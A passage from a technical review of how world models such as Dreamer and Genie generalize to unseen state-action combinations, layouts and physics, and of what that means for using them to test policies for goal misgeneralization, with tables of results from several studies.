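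Wiedemer and colleagues demonstrated this with pictures of two overlapping coloured shapes. They trained networks to draw each picture from a list of the shapes' positions, sizes, colours and types. In training, one shape kept a standard form while the other varied. An ordinary network scored an $R^2$ of 0.948 on pictures of the trained kind, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always drawing the average picture, but −0.500 over all combinations. A network of about the same size that draws each shape separately and then overlays them scored 0.957 on the trained kind and 0.951 over all combinations. Both networks learned from the same kind of data, and the difference came from the structure of the second.

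Their theorem guarantees this success if the network has the correct rule for combining the parts, fits the training data perfectly, and has data that show each part in full. If the front shape always covers the same piece of the one behind, the network can't learn what that piece looks like. The guarantee also requires every value of every factor to occur in the training data. When Wiedemer and colleagues left out a range of horizontal positions for one shape, even the structured network failed in exactly that range, though its average score fell only to 0.895. Without the extra recordings, the mouse and cheese data leave out almost the whole grid in the same way.

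These networks received the true list of properties and generated still images. A world model also has to infer the properties from frames and predict how they change, so it can fail in more ways.

### How a model comes to ignore actions

The gap also contains familiar actions in states where nobody took them. Suppose the recordings come from a policy $\pi$. If a model predicts the next state without using the action, the best it can do is to average over what the policy does there:

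$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \int T(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,da,$$

where $T$ is the real environment's response. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, this average loses nothing. Write $\pi_E(z)$ for that action and $T^\star(z,a)$ for the true next state. Every training example then has $a = \pi_E(z)$, so the predictor

$$\hat T_{\mathrm{deg}}(z,a) = T^\star(z,\pi_E(z))$$

has zero training error, although its output doesn't depend on $a$ at all. It is a model of the policy's behaviour.

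The grid has 25 cells and four moves, which make 100 cell-move pairs. A mouse that always makes the same move in a given cell covers at most 25 of them. In an open grid, a mouse heading for the top right never needs to go left or down, so those moves would be outside the product of recorded cells and recorded moves. Walls force detours that include them. If a tester commands "left" in a cell where the recorded mouse always went right, the degenerate model shows the mouse going right.

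A model that ignores the action cannot be correct on every new combination of familiar states and actions. If two familiar actions $a$ and $a'$ lead to different next states from the same $z$, its prediction $h(z)$ would have to equal both $T^\star(z,a)$ and $T^\star(z,a')$. Nam and colleagues conclude that tests on recombined states and actions can expose this fault, while tests on expert recordings cannot.

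The same problem appears in two other papers. In *UWM-JEPA* (2026), the training target is an encoding of the recorded future, which already contains the action's effect, so a predictor can match the target without using its action input. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) considers a model that exactly captures the joint distribution of actions and outcomes. Predicting the outcome of an action from this distribution requires dividing by the action's probability, which is impossible if that probability is zero.

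This can make a policy look better or worse in testing than it is. A model trained on skilled demonstrations tends to show success, so a faulty policy may pass. If the recordings come from a policy that always ran to the corner, the model may show even a cheese-seeking policy running there. A Dreamer model should be less vulnerable than one trained only on expert demonstrations, because its data include the agent's unskilled early attempts.

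In robot models, the training data clearly affects the results. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared a video model trained on six hours of human demonstrations with one trained on six hours of unsupervised robot play, in which the robot followed varied instructions that another model proposed. The two models had almost the same perceptual error on successful grasps (0.084 and 0.082), but the model trained on play had a lower error on missed grasps (0.066 against 0.080).

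Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain this with information theory in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*. They measure how much knowing the action improves a model's prediction of the next state, and prove that this improvement cannot exceed $I(A;S'\mid S)$, the information that actions carry about next states once the current state is known. This bound is zero if only one action is ever taken in each state. The theorem bounds a model's score on a particular mix of states and actions by the information in that same mix, so concluding that the training data limit the model everywhere also requires assuming that the model doesn't extrapolate well.

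They tested the idea on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target outline. They added 500 episodes, chosen for informative actions, to about 3,000 expert ones. When a weak policy controlled the agent, the resulting model predicted the agent's movements at least as well as a model trained on 300,000 expert episodes. It had more trouble with the block, recovering only 0.201 of the block's correct pixels when the policy under test pushed it away from the target. The model trained without the extra episodes recovered 0.190, and the model trained on 300,000 episodes recovered 0.282.

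Some models do respond to unusual actions. *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling* (2026) presents a robot model that can start from one picture and render grasps of different objects, or a failed grasp if the actions call for one. These are selected examples, given without a failure rate. Dreamer 4 offers firmer evidence. Hafner and colleagues trained it with action labels only for Minecraft's ordinary surface world, and with unlabeled video of the lava-filled Nether and the yellow End. Actions still controlled the generated video in both places. In an earlier experiment without any Nether video, the model generated the Nether poorly. By analogy, footage of cheese in other cells might be enough to teach a world model about moved cheese, even without a record of the mouse's actions.

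### The AnyGoal experiments

Nam and colleagues built eight variants of four standard tasks, in which the agent pursues a different goal under the same physics. They trained models only on recordings of the standard tasks and tested them on 400 episodes of each variant.

To confirm that the variants stay inside the product, they checked each factor separately. Nearly all of a variant's values had to lie within the range of the training data (except angles, which wrap around), and at least 95% had to pass each of two tests of typicality. Every factor passed. They then joined all the factors and the action into one vector, with 4 numbers for the simplest task and 33 for the most complex, and estimated how many of these vectors fell where training vectors are common. This estimate only measures how common the combinations are, so those in AnyGoal are rare in the training data but may not be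 absent.

Nam and colleagues tested five models that work from images. LeWorldModel, Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict an encoding of the next frame. The first two learn their own encoders, while DINO-WM uses a fixed pretrained one. DriftWorld and IRASim generate pictures. None of the five belongs to the Dreamer or Genie families, although IRASim, like Dreamer 4, uses a transformer to remove noise from latents. To separate errors in prediction from errors in vision, they also trained three predictors on the true state (the simulator's own positions and angles).

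One measure of success was the percentage of planning attempts that reached the goal, shown in the table. In each of 30 rounds, a search procedure tried 300 action sequences in the model and shifted towards the best. It then carried out the result in the real environment. "True state" in the table is the predictor with LeWorldModel's architecture.

| Task | What the agent does | True state | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim |
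|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** (base) | crosses between rooms through a slot | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| TR-Route | follows a triangular route | 100 | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 |
| **Push-T** (base) | pushes the block into its outline | 93 | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 |
| Avoid-T | goes to a corner without touching the block | 100 | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Stack-T | lays the block across the outline, reversed | 71 | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 |
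| Push-T Antigoal | pushes the block away from the outline | 81 | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 |
| **Insert-Peg** (base) | puts a peg into a slot | 74 | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 |
| Avoid-Peg | moves around the target box without touching the peg | 92 | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 |
| Extract-Peg | pulls the peg out and carries it away | 17 | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 |
| **Cube** (base) | picks up a cube and places it | 30 | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 |
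| Cube-Hop | moves and turns the gripper, leaving the cube alone | 95 | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 |
| Cube-Diagonal | grips the cube by opposite edges | 19 | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 |

When the predictor was given the true state, planning held up or improved in all four variants where the agent moves freely, and got worse in all four where it must handle an object. The other two true-state predictors followed the same pattern, so vision can't fully explain the failures with objects.

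Prediction errors show a similar contrast. Over five environment steps, the true-state predictors' error was 70 to 476 times as large on Stack-T as on Push-T, but only 1.2 to 1.3 times as large on Avoid-T. Even with the 476-fold increase, the mean squared error on Stack-T was only about 0.002, because the error on Push-T was tiny. Cube-Hop is an exception. It involves no handling, yet two of the three predictors made errors 14 and 30 times as large as on Cube. The third appeared to improve on both Cube variants, but only relative to an error on Cube that was about 900 times that of the best predictors.

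Working from images adds a further problem, because familiar positions in a new combination can make an unfamiliar image, which the encoder may misrepresent before the dynamics model predicts anything. On Avoid-T, which needs only free movement, the true-state predictor succeeded every time, but LeWorldModel fell from 85% to 27%. The Sensorimotor model, which has the same basic architecture but also learns to infer actions from successive encodings, stayed at 85%. In TwoRoom only the agent's position changes, so TR-Route's images are familiar too. Three of the five image models still planned worse there, although all but one predicted the next step better than on the base task, so a representation can be easy to predict but poorly arranged for planning.

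IRASim's prediction error never rose by more than half on any variant, but planning with it hardly ever succeeded on Push-T or its variants. Nam and colleagues warn that a low error over a whole image can hide small changes that decide the task. Those could include changes to a coin, which takes up few pixels.

For testing a policy, prediction error matters more than planning success. A planner can choose any route that works, so it can avoid places where the model is wrong, but a policy follows its own route, and the model has to be right along it. The planning figures also don't separate model error from task difficulty, because some variants may be harder than their base tasks and there is no model trained on the variants to compare with.

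Nam and colleagues also looked for signs of ignored actions. They held a state fixed, replaced the recorded action $a$ with each of a set of nine familiar actions $\mathcal A_{\mathrm{cf}}$, and measured how much the model's internal representation $\phi_\theta$ changed:

$$S_\theta(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A_{\mathrm{cf}}|} \sum_{a' \in \mathcal A_{\mathrm{cf}}} \left\lVert \phi_\theta(s,a) - \phi_\theta(s,a') \right\rVert_2 .$$

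In LeWorldModel, sensitivity to actions was lower where experts behave most predictably. In Push-T, this happens far from the block, where experts nearly always move towards it, and Avoid-T sends the agent into those areas. Low sensitivity does not prove that a prediction is wrong, since some actions have little effect. Narrow data can't fully explain the Avoid-T failure, because the true-state predictor had the same architecture and learned from the same experts.

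A tester could easily repeat this measurement before a CoinRun test by taking the frame just before the coin, commanding a jump, a stop and a step back, and checking whether the next frames differ as they should. Kim and colleagues go further and compute from the training data whether a model is reliable enough for a given decision. In simulated block pushing, decisions that passed their check fell short of the best available action by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.38 for those that failed. The visual quality of the generated video did not show which decisions were good.

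### When recombination can succeed

A world model can be right about a scene it has no data on if each part of the scene depends on only a few things, and those few are familiar. Nam and colleagues state this as a sufficient condition. Let $r$ be the current regime, such as free movement, contact or grasping, and let $u_k$ be the few variables that determine the next value of factor $k$ in that regime:

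$$z_{k,t+1} = T_{k,r_t}(u_{k,t}).$$

The condition is that $\mathcal U_{k,r}^{\mathrm{te}} \subseteq \mathcal U_{k,r}^{\mathrm{tr}}$ for every factor and regime, so that each mechanism $T_{k,r}$ receives only inputs from its trained range even when the state as a whole is new. If the model's error on each mechanism within that range is at most $\epsilon_{k,r}$, its error on the whole next state is at most $\sqrt{\sum_k \epsilon_{k,r_t}^2}$. In *MoCoDA*, Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022) had already proved that a model can generalize in this way if its builders know which variables affect which. They used such a model to generate unseen combinations, then used these to train a policy for a robot task that standard methods failed to learn from the recordings.

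The hard part is learning which variables matter. Nam and colleagues assume that the model has already done this and don't claim that expert recordings are enough. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) prove in *I Act Therefore I Am* that a certain kind of model can recover $d$ separate state variables if at least $2d+1$ actions affect them in sufficiently different ways. The coordinates of a mouse and a piece of cheese make four variables, which would require at least nine actions. Even with nine actions, the cheese would fail the condition because no action changes how it behaves before the mouse reaches it. The theorem gives only sufficient conditions, so a model may still recover the cheese's coordinates when they aren't met.

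In CoinRun, the character's movement depends on its own position and speed, the action, and the nearby ground and enemies. All of these occur in the middle of ordinary levels, so the condition should hold. The coin only has to stay in place. Its position is new relative to the start of the level, so the condition fails by that measure. But an approaching coin is familiar relative to the character, because in every training level it came into view on the right and got closer. A coin behind the character is new by either measure, because in training the end wall stood right behind the coin and left no room to get past. A model might well fail to render the coin at that point, but by then the tester has already seen the policy run past it.

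The model is less certain to learn the rule that ends the level. The level should end when the character touches the coin, but the training data fit another rule equally well, that it ends when the character reaches the spot in front of the end wall, where the coin always sits. The same coincidence gave the policy its proxy goal. A model that learned the second rule could draw a mid-level coin perfectly and then let the character run through it with no effect. Training on more ordinary levels would not correct this, but training on recordings of a character touching a coin elsewhere would.

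A pushed block meets the condition less easily. Push-T's state and action consist of seven numbers: two for the agent's position, three for the block's position and angle, and two for the action. When the agent moves freely, its next position depends on four of these. Once it touches the block, the block's next position can depend on all seven, so any new combination of the seven is also a new input to the mechanism. In principle, the result of a push depends only on where it lands on the block and in which direction, not on where the block lies on the table. A network with that symmetry built in would have far less to learn, but an ordinary one has to learn it from data in which experts push the block only towards the target outline. This fits the large errors on Stack-T and the small ones on Avoid-T.

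Objects can also come to depend on each other over time. Pitis and colleagues give the example of pool balls that are too far apart to affect each other now, although later collisions will make each ball's path depend on the others. Short rollouts in free space are therefore the safest to rely on. Many tests for a wrong goal need little more than that, because an observer can see that a robot is reaching for a cup's old position before it touches anything.

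## New layouts and new objects

A world model's tokenizer may have no suitable latent for a layout or object that is missing from the training data. If it encodes the opening scene wrongly as a result, even a short rollout is misleading, because the dynamics model bases all its predictions on that encoding.

### A maze with the wrong walls

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) introduces MMBench2, a dataset for studying where such errors arise. It has 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking robots, mazes and Atari games, with the true action and reward at every step. It mixes expert play with clumsy and random behaviour, so a model trained on it should be less likely to ignore actions than one trained only on expert recordings. Two hundred tasks are for training, and Hansen and Wang designed the other ten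 to be new. Each task comes with its simulator, so anyone can compare a model's imagined rollout with the true outcome.

Researchers trained a 350-million-parameter model closely based on the design of Dreamer 4 and sorted its hallucinations into three kinds by which part of the model fails.

- In a perceptual hallucination, the tokenizer's version of a frame already differs from the frame itself, before the model has predicted anything.
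- In an action-marginalized hallucination, the dynamics model mostly ignores the action and shows an average future. Nam and colleagues looked for the same fault in AnyGoal.
- In a scene-diverging hallucination, something impossible happens during a longer rollout. For example, the ball in Pong goes out of play and then jumps back.

Perceptual hallucination matters most for new layouts. Hansen and Wang give the example of a maze that is not in the training data. After the tokenizer encodes and decodes the picture, the agent and the goal are in the right places, but the walls are those of a maze from the training data. The dynamics model then bases its predictions on the wrong walls.

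The tokenizer's training may encourage this. The tokenizer compresses each frame from about 150,000 numbers to 4,096, and training hides up to 90% of the picture. If the data contain only a few mazes, the tokenizer can fill in the hidden part by identifying the maze from the visible part. This works well for familiar mazes, but given a new one, the tokenizer would produce the closest familiar maze.

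How much a rendering error damages a test depends on whether it changes the feature that distinguishes one policy from another. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, that feature is the position of the cheese. If the error changes only the walls and leaves the cheese in its new place, an observer can still see whether the policy heads for the cheese or the top right corner. But in a CoinRun level that doubles back, so that the character must go left to reach the coin, the distinguishing feature is the layout. If the tokenizer replaces it with an ordinary level, a policy that only goes right will reach the coin and pass.

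### How much the tokenizer loses

Hansen and Wang measure reconstruction with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the original picture with the decoded one pixel by pixel:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. The unit is the decibel (dB), and higher is better. A drop of 20 dB means that the typical error is ten times as large.

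The researchers' tokenizer scored 38.29 dB on ten of the training tasks, a typical error of about 1.2% of the brightness range, and 17.34 dB on the ten new tasks, an error of about 14%. They ran the same pictures through four publicly available tokenizers that other teams had trained on datasets several orders of magnitude larger.

| Tokenizer | Ten MMBench2 training tasks (dB) | Ten new tasks (dB) |
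|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Wang's | 38.29 | 17.34 |
| Wan 2.1 VAE | 36.45 | 36.62 |
| SD-VAE-MSE | 33.32 | 32.39 |
| Cosmos-CV8x8x8 | 32.80 | 32.72 |
| DC-AE-f32c32 | 31.49 | 32.15 |

The broad tokenizers lost at most 0.93 dB on the new tasks, and two scored slightly higher there. The MMBench2 training tasks were probably unfamiliar to these tokenizers too, so this doesn't quite compare familiar scenes with unfamiliar ones. But it shows that a tokenizer can encode new layouts accurately if it has learned from enough other pictures. Wan's latents are the same size as Hansen and Wang's, so the difference isn't due to larger latents.

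Poor encoding led to poor rollouts. On the ten new tasks, the videos generated by Hansen and Wang's model were 12.4 dB worse than a video that simply repeats the last frame, but they were 3.0 dB better on the ten training tasks. The model's predictions also depended less on actions in the new tasks. Replacing the recorded actions with those from other recordings raised its prediction error by only 12%, compared with 59% on the training tasks. An action-marginalized hallucination can therefore accompany a perceptual one, perhaps because the dynamics model had little training data showing how actions affect the latents that poor encoding produces.

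Most of the error came from the tokenizer. When Hansen and Wang updated only the dynamics model, using 50 recordings of random behaviour from each task, the rollouts on the new tasks were still 11.3 dB worse than a frozen picture. When they also updated the tokenizer, the rollouts were 2.7 dB better than a frozen picture.

One remedy is to build the world model on a tokenizer trained on broad data from the start. Hansen and Wang consider this promising, but they compared only reconstruction. A dynamics model trained on a handful of mazes might still revert to predicting one of them after a few steps, even if the first frame is perfect.

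### Planning in a changed maze

Jha and colleagues used the same 350-million-parameter model as the starting point for CausalDreamer, and tested both models by planning with them. The planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward over the next 32 steps. Scores run from 0 for random actions to 1 for an expert, and each is an average over 20 episodes. The table compares each changed task with the original, which was in the training data.

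| What changed | Base model, original task | Base model, changed task | CausalDreamer, original task | CausalDreamer, changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, catching a ball in a cup | 0.120 | 0.088 | 0.172 | 0.175 |
| Background, turning a spinner | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.316 |
| Object, a banana to push instead of a cube | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.072 | 0.222 |
| Layout, first maze | 0.447 | 0.260 | 0.494 | 0.240 |
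| Layout, second maze | 0.524 | 0.388 | 0.398 | 0.363 |
| Layout, third maze | 0.568 | 0.647 | 0.569 | 0.527 |
| New environment (average of four) | – | 0.028 | – | −0.055 |

Neither model planned meaningfully better than chance in the new environments. Changing the backgrounds did little harm, but the base model was already so poor at the original tasks that its performance could not have fallen much. CausalDreamer did better with the banana than with the cube it had trained on, but the scores were again so low that this is weak evidence about how well it rendered either object.

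The maze results are more surprising. Hansen and Wang use mazes as their example of a scene that the tokenizer gets wrong, yet both models scored far above chance in all three new mazes. The base model's average score fell only from 0.51 to 0.43.

One likely reason is that the planner keeps receiving real frames. It imagines 32 steps, carries out the first 16 in the real simulator, and then plans again from the resulting state, which would happen about a dozen times in a 200-step episode. The new frames correct the agent's position, though they wouldn't cure a perceptual hallucination, since the tokenizer could draw the same wrong walls every time. If a plan leads through a wall that is missing from the model's version of the maze, the real agent stops at the wall and the next plan starts from there. The agent can therefore make a good deal of progress even when the model's maze is wrong.

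A test that runs wholly in imagination lacks this help. The agent would pass through the place where the real wall stands, and the rest of the rollout would show it somewhere it couldn't have reached. A policy might appear to get to the cheese by an impossible route, or to get stuck behind a wall that doesn't exist. Planning scores from real environments therefore overstate how well a world model would work as a test environment.

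CausalDreamer beat the base model on both changed backgrounds and on the banana, but did worse in all three changed mazes. This is expected, because Jha and colleagues left the tokenizer unchanged, and regrouping its latents can't restore walls the tokenizer has already lost. But they didn't test the differences for statistical significance, and some are small.

Hansen and Wang also tested planning on all ten new tasks without further training, and report an average score of 0.276, against 0.118 for random actions. These scores aren't comparable with those of Jha and colleagues, who set random actions at 0. As Jha and colleagues point out, Hansen and Wang don't state which returns correspond to 0 and 1 on their scale. Hansen and Wang's planner also started each search from actions proposed by a policy trained to imitate the recordings, so the policy may account for part of the score.

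### Flying on imagined depth images

If a tokenizer or encoder replaces new layouts with familiar ones because it was trained on too few layouts, training it on a wider variety should help. Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026), in *Flying on Imagination*, tested this with DreamerV3 and a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. The drone has a depth camera, which records the distance to objects in front of it, and must reach a target without hitting anything.

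Researchers trained four world models in a simulated room containing five tall panels. The first model trained with the panels in one fixed arrangement, and the second with five fixed arrangements. For the third, the panels moved every episode, following a sequence that spreads positions evenly over the room. For the fourth, every position was chosen independently at random. The researchers then used each model to train a separate policy.

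Zanatta and colleagues gave each model one second of real observations and had it predict the rest. The first column of figures below shows the mean squared error of these predictions in randomly arranged rooms, measured before policy training. The other columns show the policies' success rates in flights with working sensors.

| Panel arrangements in training | Imagination error, random rooms | Success, random rooms | Success, ten panels instead of five | Success, real L-shaped corridor |
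|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.07 | 75.0% | 54.5% | 0 of 3 |
| Five | 3.56 | 90.0% | 55.5% | 3 of 3 |
| Evenly spread | 2.50 | 89.5% | 72.0% | 3 of 3 |
| Independently random | 1.47 | 88.0% | 67.0% | 3 of 3 |

The error in the model's imagination in random rooms was slightly higher with five arrangements than with one. It fell only when the panels moved continuously, perhaps because a network can memorize five arrangements but has to learn something more general when there is no fixed set.

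The policy trained with five arrangements succeeded in 90% of random rooms, although its world model predicted those rooms worst. A drone with working sensors only has to avoid what is in front of it, which is easier than predicting the whole room accurately without sensors. A policy's success in new layouts therefore doesn't show that the world model it was trained in renders them well.

The real flights support the same conclusion. With five panels arranged much as in the simulator, all four policies reached the target in every trial. In an L-shaped corridor with industrial objects instead of panels, the policy trained on a single arrangement failed all three trials, and the others succeeded in all of theirs. The corridor differed from the simulation in both its shape and its obstacles, so either could have caused the failure. The failure could also have arisen in the policy rather than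 in the world model's encoding of the scene.

Zanatta and colleagues also cut off the sensors during flight. After 2.5 seconds of real input, the drone flew on depth images and position estimates predicted by the world model. With each of the four models, it flew 12 metres past two panels without a collision. On a longer flight past five obstacles, the sensors came back on for 2.5 seconds after every 5 seconds of prediction. The drone flew 24.7 metres in 27.9 seconds, covering 76% of the distance on predictions alone. The error of the predicted images rose from 0.030 in the first half-second without sensors to 0.048 after 5 seconds, and the predictions recovered once the sensors came back on.

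These flights are good evidence that a Dreamer model can sustain a realistic scene for several seconds while a policy acts on it. But they took place in panel-lined corridors like those in training. Zanatta and colleagues report no flights on imagination in the L-shaped corridor, where the model would have had to generate whatever lay around the bend. A model trained only in a rectangular room would probably continue the corridor straight ahead.

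### Reaching for where the object used to be

Moving an object is a smaller change than rebuilding the walls, but it often matters more for goal misgeneralization. In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) moved the target and the other objects in six simulated tasks where a robot arm has to pick something up. A version of $\pi_{0.5}$, a leading robot policy, that was trained on the original layout succeeded in 1.7% of attempts. A second policy, Cosmos Policy, never succeeded. The arms often grasped at empty space near the target's old position or picked up the wrong object.

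One system plans with a world model. A general-purpose vision-language model proposes a movement based on the scene, and the world model generates a video of the result. The vision-language model uses this video to correct obvious mistakes, such as a collision, then compares videos of several slight variations of the movement and chooses one. The system succeeded in 82.0% of attempts, compared with 37.7% without the generated videos.

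Zhang and colleagues had adapted the world model to these tasks using only demonstrations from the original layout. Its useful predictions therefore extended to object positions that those demonstrations lacked. The model had two advantages over Hansen and Wang's. It is built on a Wan video model and uses that model's tokenizer, which was the most accurate on Hansen and Wang's new tasks. It also receives each action as a picture. A program calculates where the robot's joints will be and draws them as a skeleton from the camera's viewpoint, so the world model can learn how the surroundings respond without also having to learn how motor commands move the arm.

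The skeleton pictures seem to make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues had the image-and-language model choose the best of several candidate actions twice, once from imagined videos and once from the simulator's true ones. With skeleton pictures, the two choices agreed 82%, 90% and 78% of the time in three settings, compared with 52%, 64% and 44% for a world model that received actions as numbers. Zhang and colleagues stress that the two choices can agree and both be wrong. Agreement is still a more relevant measure than PSNR, because it depends on the parts of the video that affect the decision.

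Like Jha and colleagues' planner, this one received a real picture before each new decision. It could also avoid the faulty policy's actions, whereas a model used to test that policy has to render them correctly. Here, the model would have to show the gripper closing on nothing at the target's old position. Every successful demonstration of that movement in the original layout ended with an object in the gripper, so a model might wrongly make the object appear there, and the policy would pass the test.

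The results of two other planning methods are consistent with a correct rendering. SAILOR and GPC-RANK used the same world model differently, to choose among or refine actions proposed by existing robot policies, and succeeded in 3.7% and 2.7% of attempts. If most of the proposed actions led to the old position, choosing among them would help little even if the videos were accurate. But the low scores don't establish that the videos showed an empty gripper, because a model that wrongly showed success would also have led the planner to carry out bad proposals.

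### Objects that disappear

Moving an object can reveal a wrong goal only if the latent state still represents that object. In *Dreaming*, Okada and Taniguchi (2020) found that the first version of Dreamer often lost small or thin objects, a problem they called object vanishing, even though those objects were in its training data. The tokenizer or encoder learns by reducing error over the whole image, and a small object contributes so little to that error that training hardly penalizes leaving it out.

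The effect on control was sometimes drastic. In a task where a simulated arm must touch a small target, Dreamer scored 8, while Okada and Taniguchi's alternative scored 868. In an easier version with a larger target, Dreamer scored 947 and the alternative 905. Their method discards the decoder and trains the latents to distinguish one frame from another, so the model isn't rewarded for drawing large areas of background accurately. But in a running task, it failed to capture the floor's checkered pattern, which indicates how fast the runner is moving.

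PSNR is also nearly insensitive to this problem. Suppose a coin covers 0.2% of the picture and differs from its background by half the brightness range. If the tokenizer removes the coin and reproduces every other pixel perfectly, the mean squared error is 0.002 × 0.5² = 0.0005 and the PSNR is 33 dB. That is slightly higher than the PSNR of three of the four broad tokenizers on Hansen and Wang's new tasks. A tokenizer with an excellent average PSNR could therefore delete the object the test depends on.

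Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, added two large grey boxes to simulated robot tasks. The boxes wobbled in every scene but had no effect on the task. The team then measured how well a linear formula could recover the positions of things in the scene from each model's latents, using $R^2$, where 1 is perfect.

In the task of lifting a small object, latents from their version of Dreamer gave 0.81 for the useless boxes and only 0.46 for the gripper and the object together, as one would expect if large things crowd out small ones. But when the robot had to move a can, the same kind of model gave 0.01 for the boxes and 0.79 for the gripper and the can. Over all six tasks, one of which had a moving dot and a sliding bar as distractions instead of boxes, the averages were 0.19 for the distractions and 0.68 for the things that mattered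 to the task. It isn't clear why the figure for the boxes was high in one task and low in another. A low figure also doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a linear formula may fail to find it.

A latent's decoded picture may show objects that the latent doesn't encode. Hegde and colleagues trained a decoder for a model whose latents contain almost no trace of the boxes. In its pictures of the lifting task, the boxes were sometimes missing and sometimes in the wrong place. Hegde and colleagues think the misplaced boxes came from the decoder rather than the latents. Similarly, a decoder trained on levels that all contain a coin could show the tester a coin that the policy has no information about.

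In both studies, the objects that disappeared had been in the training data. An object with a new appearance could also disappear, or the model could render it as something familiar. There is little direct evidence on this. The banana is the only new object in Jha and colleagues' tasks, and for it they measured reward, not whether the decoded picture still showed a banana.

### New layouts in text

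World models that predict text have performed much better on new layouts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household jobs such as cooling a mug and putting it in a coffee machine. The models had to produce the game's reply to each command. A model trained on 40,000 recorded episodes predicted the exact reply more than 99% of the time.

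Li and colleagues also tested familiar types of room with new layouts, and entirely new types of room. In both cases, agents succeeded about as often inside the language model as in the real game. They conclude that the model had learned how such environments work in general rather than just memorizing particular rooms.

However, Li and colleagues gave the model a complete written inventory at the start of each episode, including things the agent couldn't see, such as a mug inside a closed cabinet. The model only had to look up what was where and keep track of changes. A world model that works from pixels has to extract the layout from a picture, compress it, and preserve it from frame to frame, and most of the failures above occur in those steps. Text also avoids the tokenizer problem, because a language model's tokenizer can encode the word "mug" without loss wherever the mug is. A new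 room is therefore mostly a new combination of familiar words.

The language models did less well without a full list of what the environment contained. In TextWorld, a text adventure for which Li and colleagues had no complete description of the starting state, the share of exact predictions fell to about 70%, although some of the mismatches were only differences in wording. In a simulated online shop, the model had to invent the search results. Li and colleagues had an agent make purchases inside the model, then repeated its actions in the shop itself. Those actions succeeded only 56% as often as the agent did when it shopped there directly. When they gave the model real search results to start with, this figure rose to nearly 100%.

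A tester has no equally reliable way to give Dreamer or Genie a written inventory.

### Which changes are likely to survive

Of the changes considered here, a familiar object's new position is the most likely to be encoded correctly, provided the object is large enough and the tokenizer was trained on varied images. World Action Planner could hardly have succeeded so often if the moved objects had disappeared or returned to their old positions. A new background seems fairly safe for planning, though a policy may react to it. New walls are riskier because a tokenizer trained on a limited set of scenes may replace them with familiar ones, and the drone experiments suggest that adding a few more fixed layouts to the training data isn't enough to prevent this. Both models that Jha and colleagues tested failed in entirely new environments.

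Genie 3 and Genie 4 presumably learned from much more varied scenes than any Dreamer model discussed here, so their encoders may behave more like Wan's. These experiments didn't include either model, and encoders trained on varied data might still fail to preserve small objects.

Before the policy takes a step, a tester can catch many of these errors by encoding the opening frame, decoding it, and looking for the feature that distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy. An average over all the pixels is not enough, as the missing coin illustrates. For a coin halfway along an ordinary CoinRun level, the tester should check that the coin is there and in the right place. For a level that doubles back, the tester should trace the path from the character to the coin and confirm that it still requires going left. Hansen and Wang also derive automatic warning signals from the model, which could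 flag a problem that develops later in the rollout.

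## Physical values outside the trained range and changed rules

Decoding the opening frame can confirm that the coin is in the right place, but a single frame doesn't show how strong gravity is, how fast an enemy moves or whether a key opens a door. A rollout can therefore start from a perfect frame and still go wrong.

Suppose the real environment follows the rule

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t; \lambda),$$

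where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action and $\lambda$ a set of constants such as the strength of gravity. An enemy moving at twice its usual speed is a new value of $s_t$ under the same law. A model could in principle predict its path from the training data, because slower enemies obey the same law. If keys stop opening doors, $F$ itself is different, and recordings of the old game contain no trace of the new rule. Someone has to describe it to the model or show it in operation.

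Gravity at half strength can be either a value outside the trained range or a changed rule, depending on the training data. If gravity varied in the data, a model could learn how it affects a fall and extend the pattern. If gravity was always the same, as in CoinRun, the data don't show what weaker gravity would do, so half gravity is in effect a new rule.

A changed rule can be a good test for a wrong goal. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, one proxy goal was collecting keys that open chests. If the keys stopped working and the policy kept collecting them even though it could observe the change, it would probably be pursuing keys for their own sake. A new physical value is less likely to distinguish between two goals, but it affects whether the policy looks competent. With the same take-off speed, a jump under half gravity goes twice as high and twice as far. A world model that kept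 the usual gravity would show the character falling into gaps it could actually clear.

### The same law at new values

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video models on simulated balls to test whether the models could learn laws of motion from video alone. The balls move in a flat world ten units across. In some videos one ball rolls at constant speed, in others two balls collide head-on, and in the rest a ball falls under gravity while moving sideways. The model receives the first three of each video's 32 frames, which are enough to determine how fast the balls are moving, and generates the rest.

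Kang and colleagues trained models of 22.5 million to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million videos. Like Dreamer 4's dynamics model, these are transformers that remove noise from latents, but they don't take actions as input and they generate the whole clip at once. Balls in the training videos had speeds from 1 to 4 and radii from 0.7 to 1.5. The tests used speeds below 0.8 or from 4.5 to 6, and radii as small as 0.3 or as large as 2.

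The measure of error is the average difference between the true velocity $v$ and the velocity $\hat v$ in the generated video, over $N$ balls and a set $T$ of usable frames:

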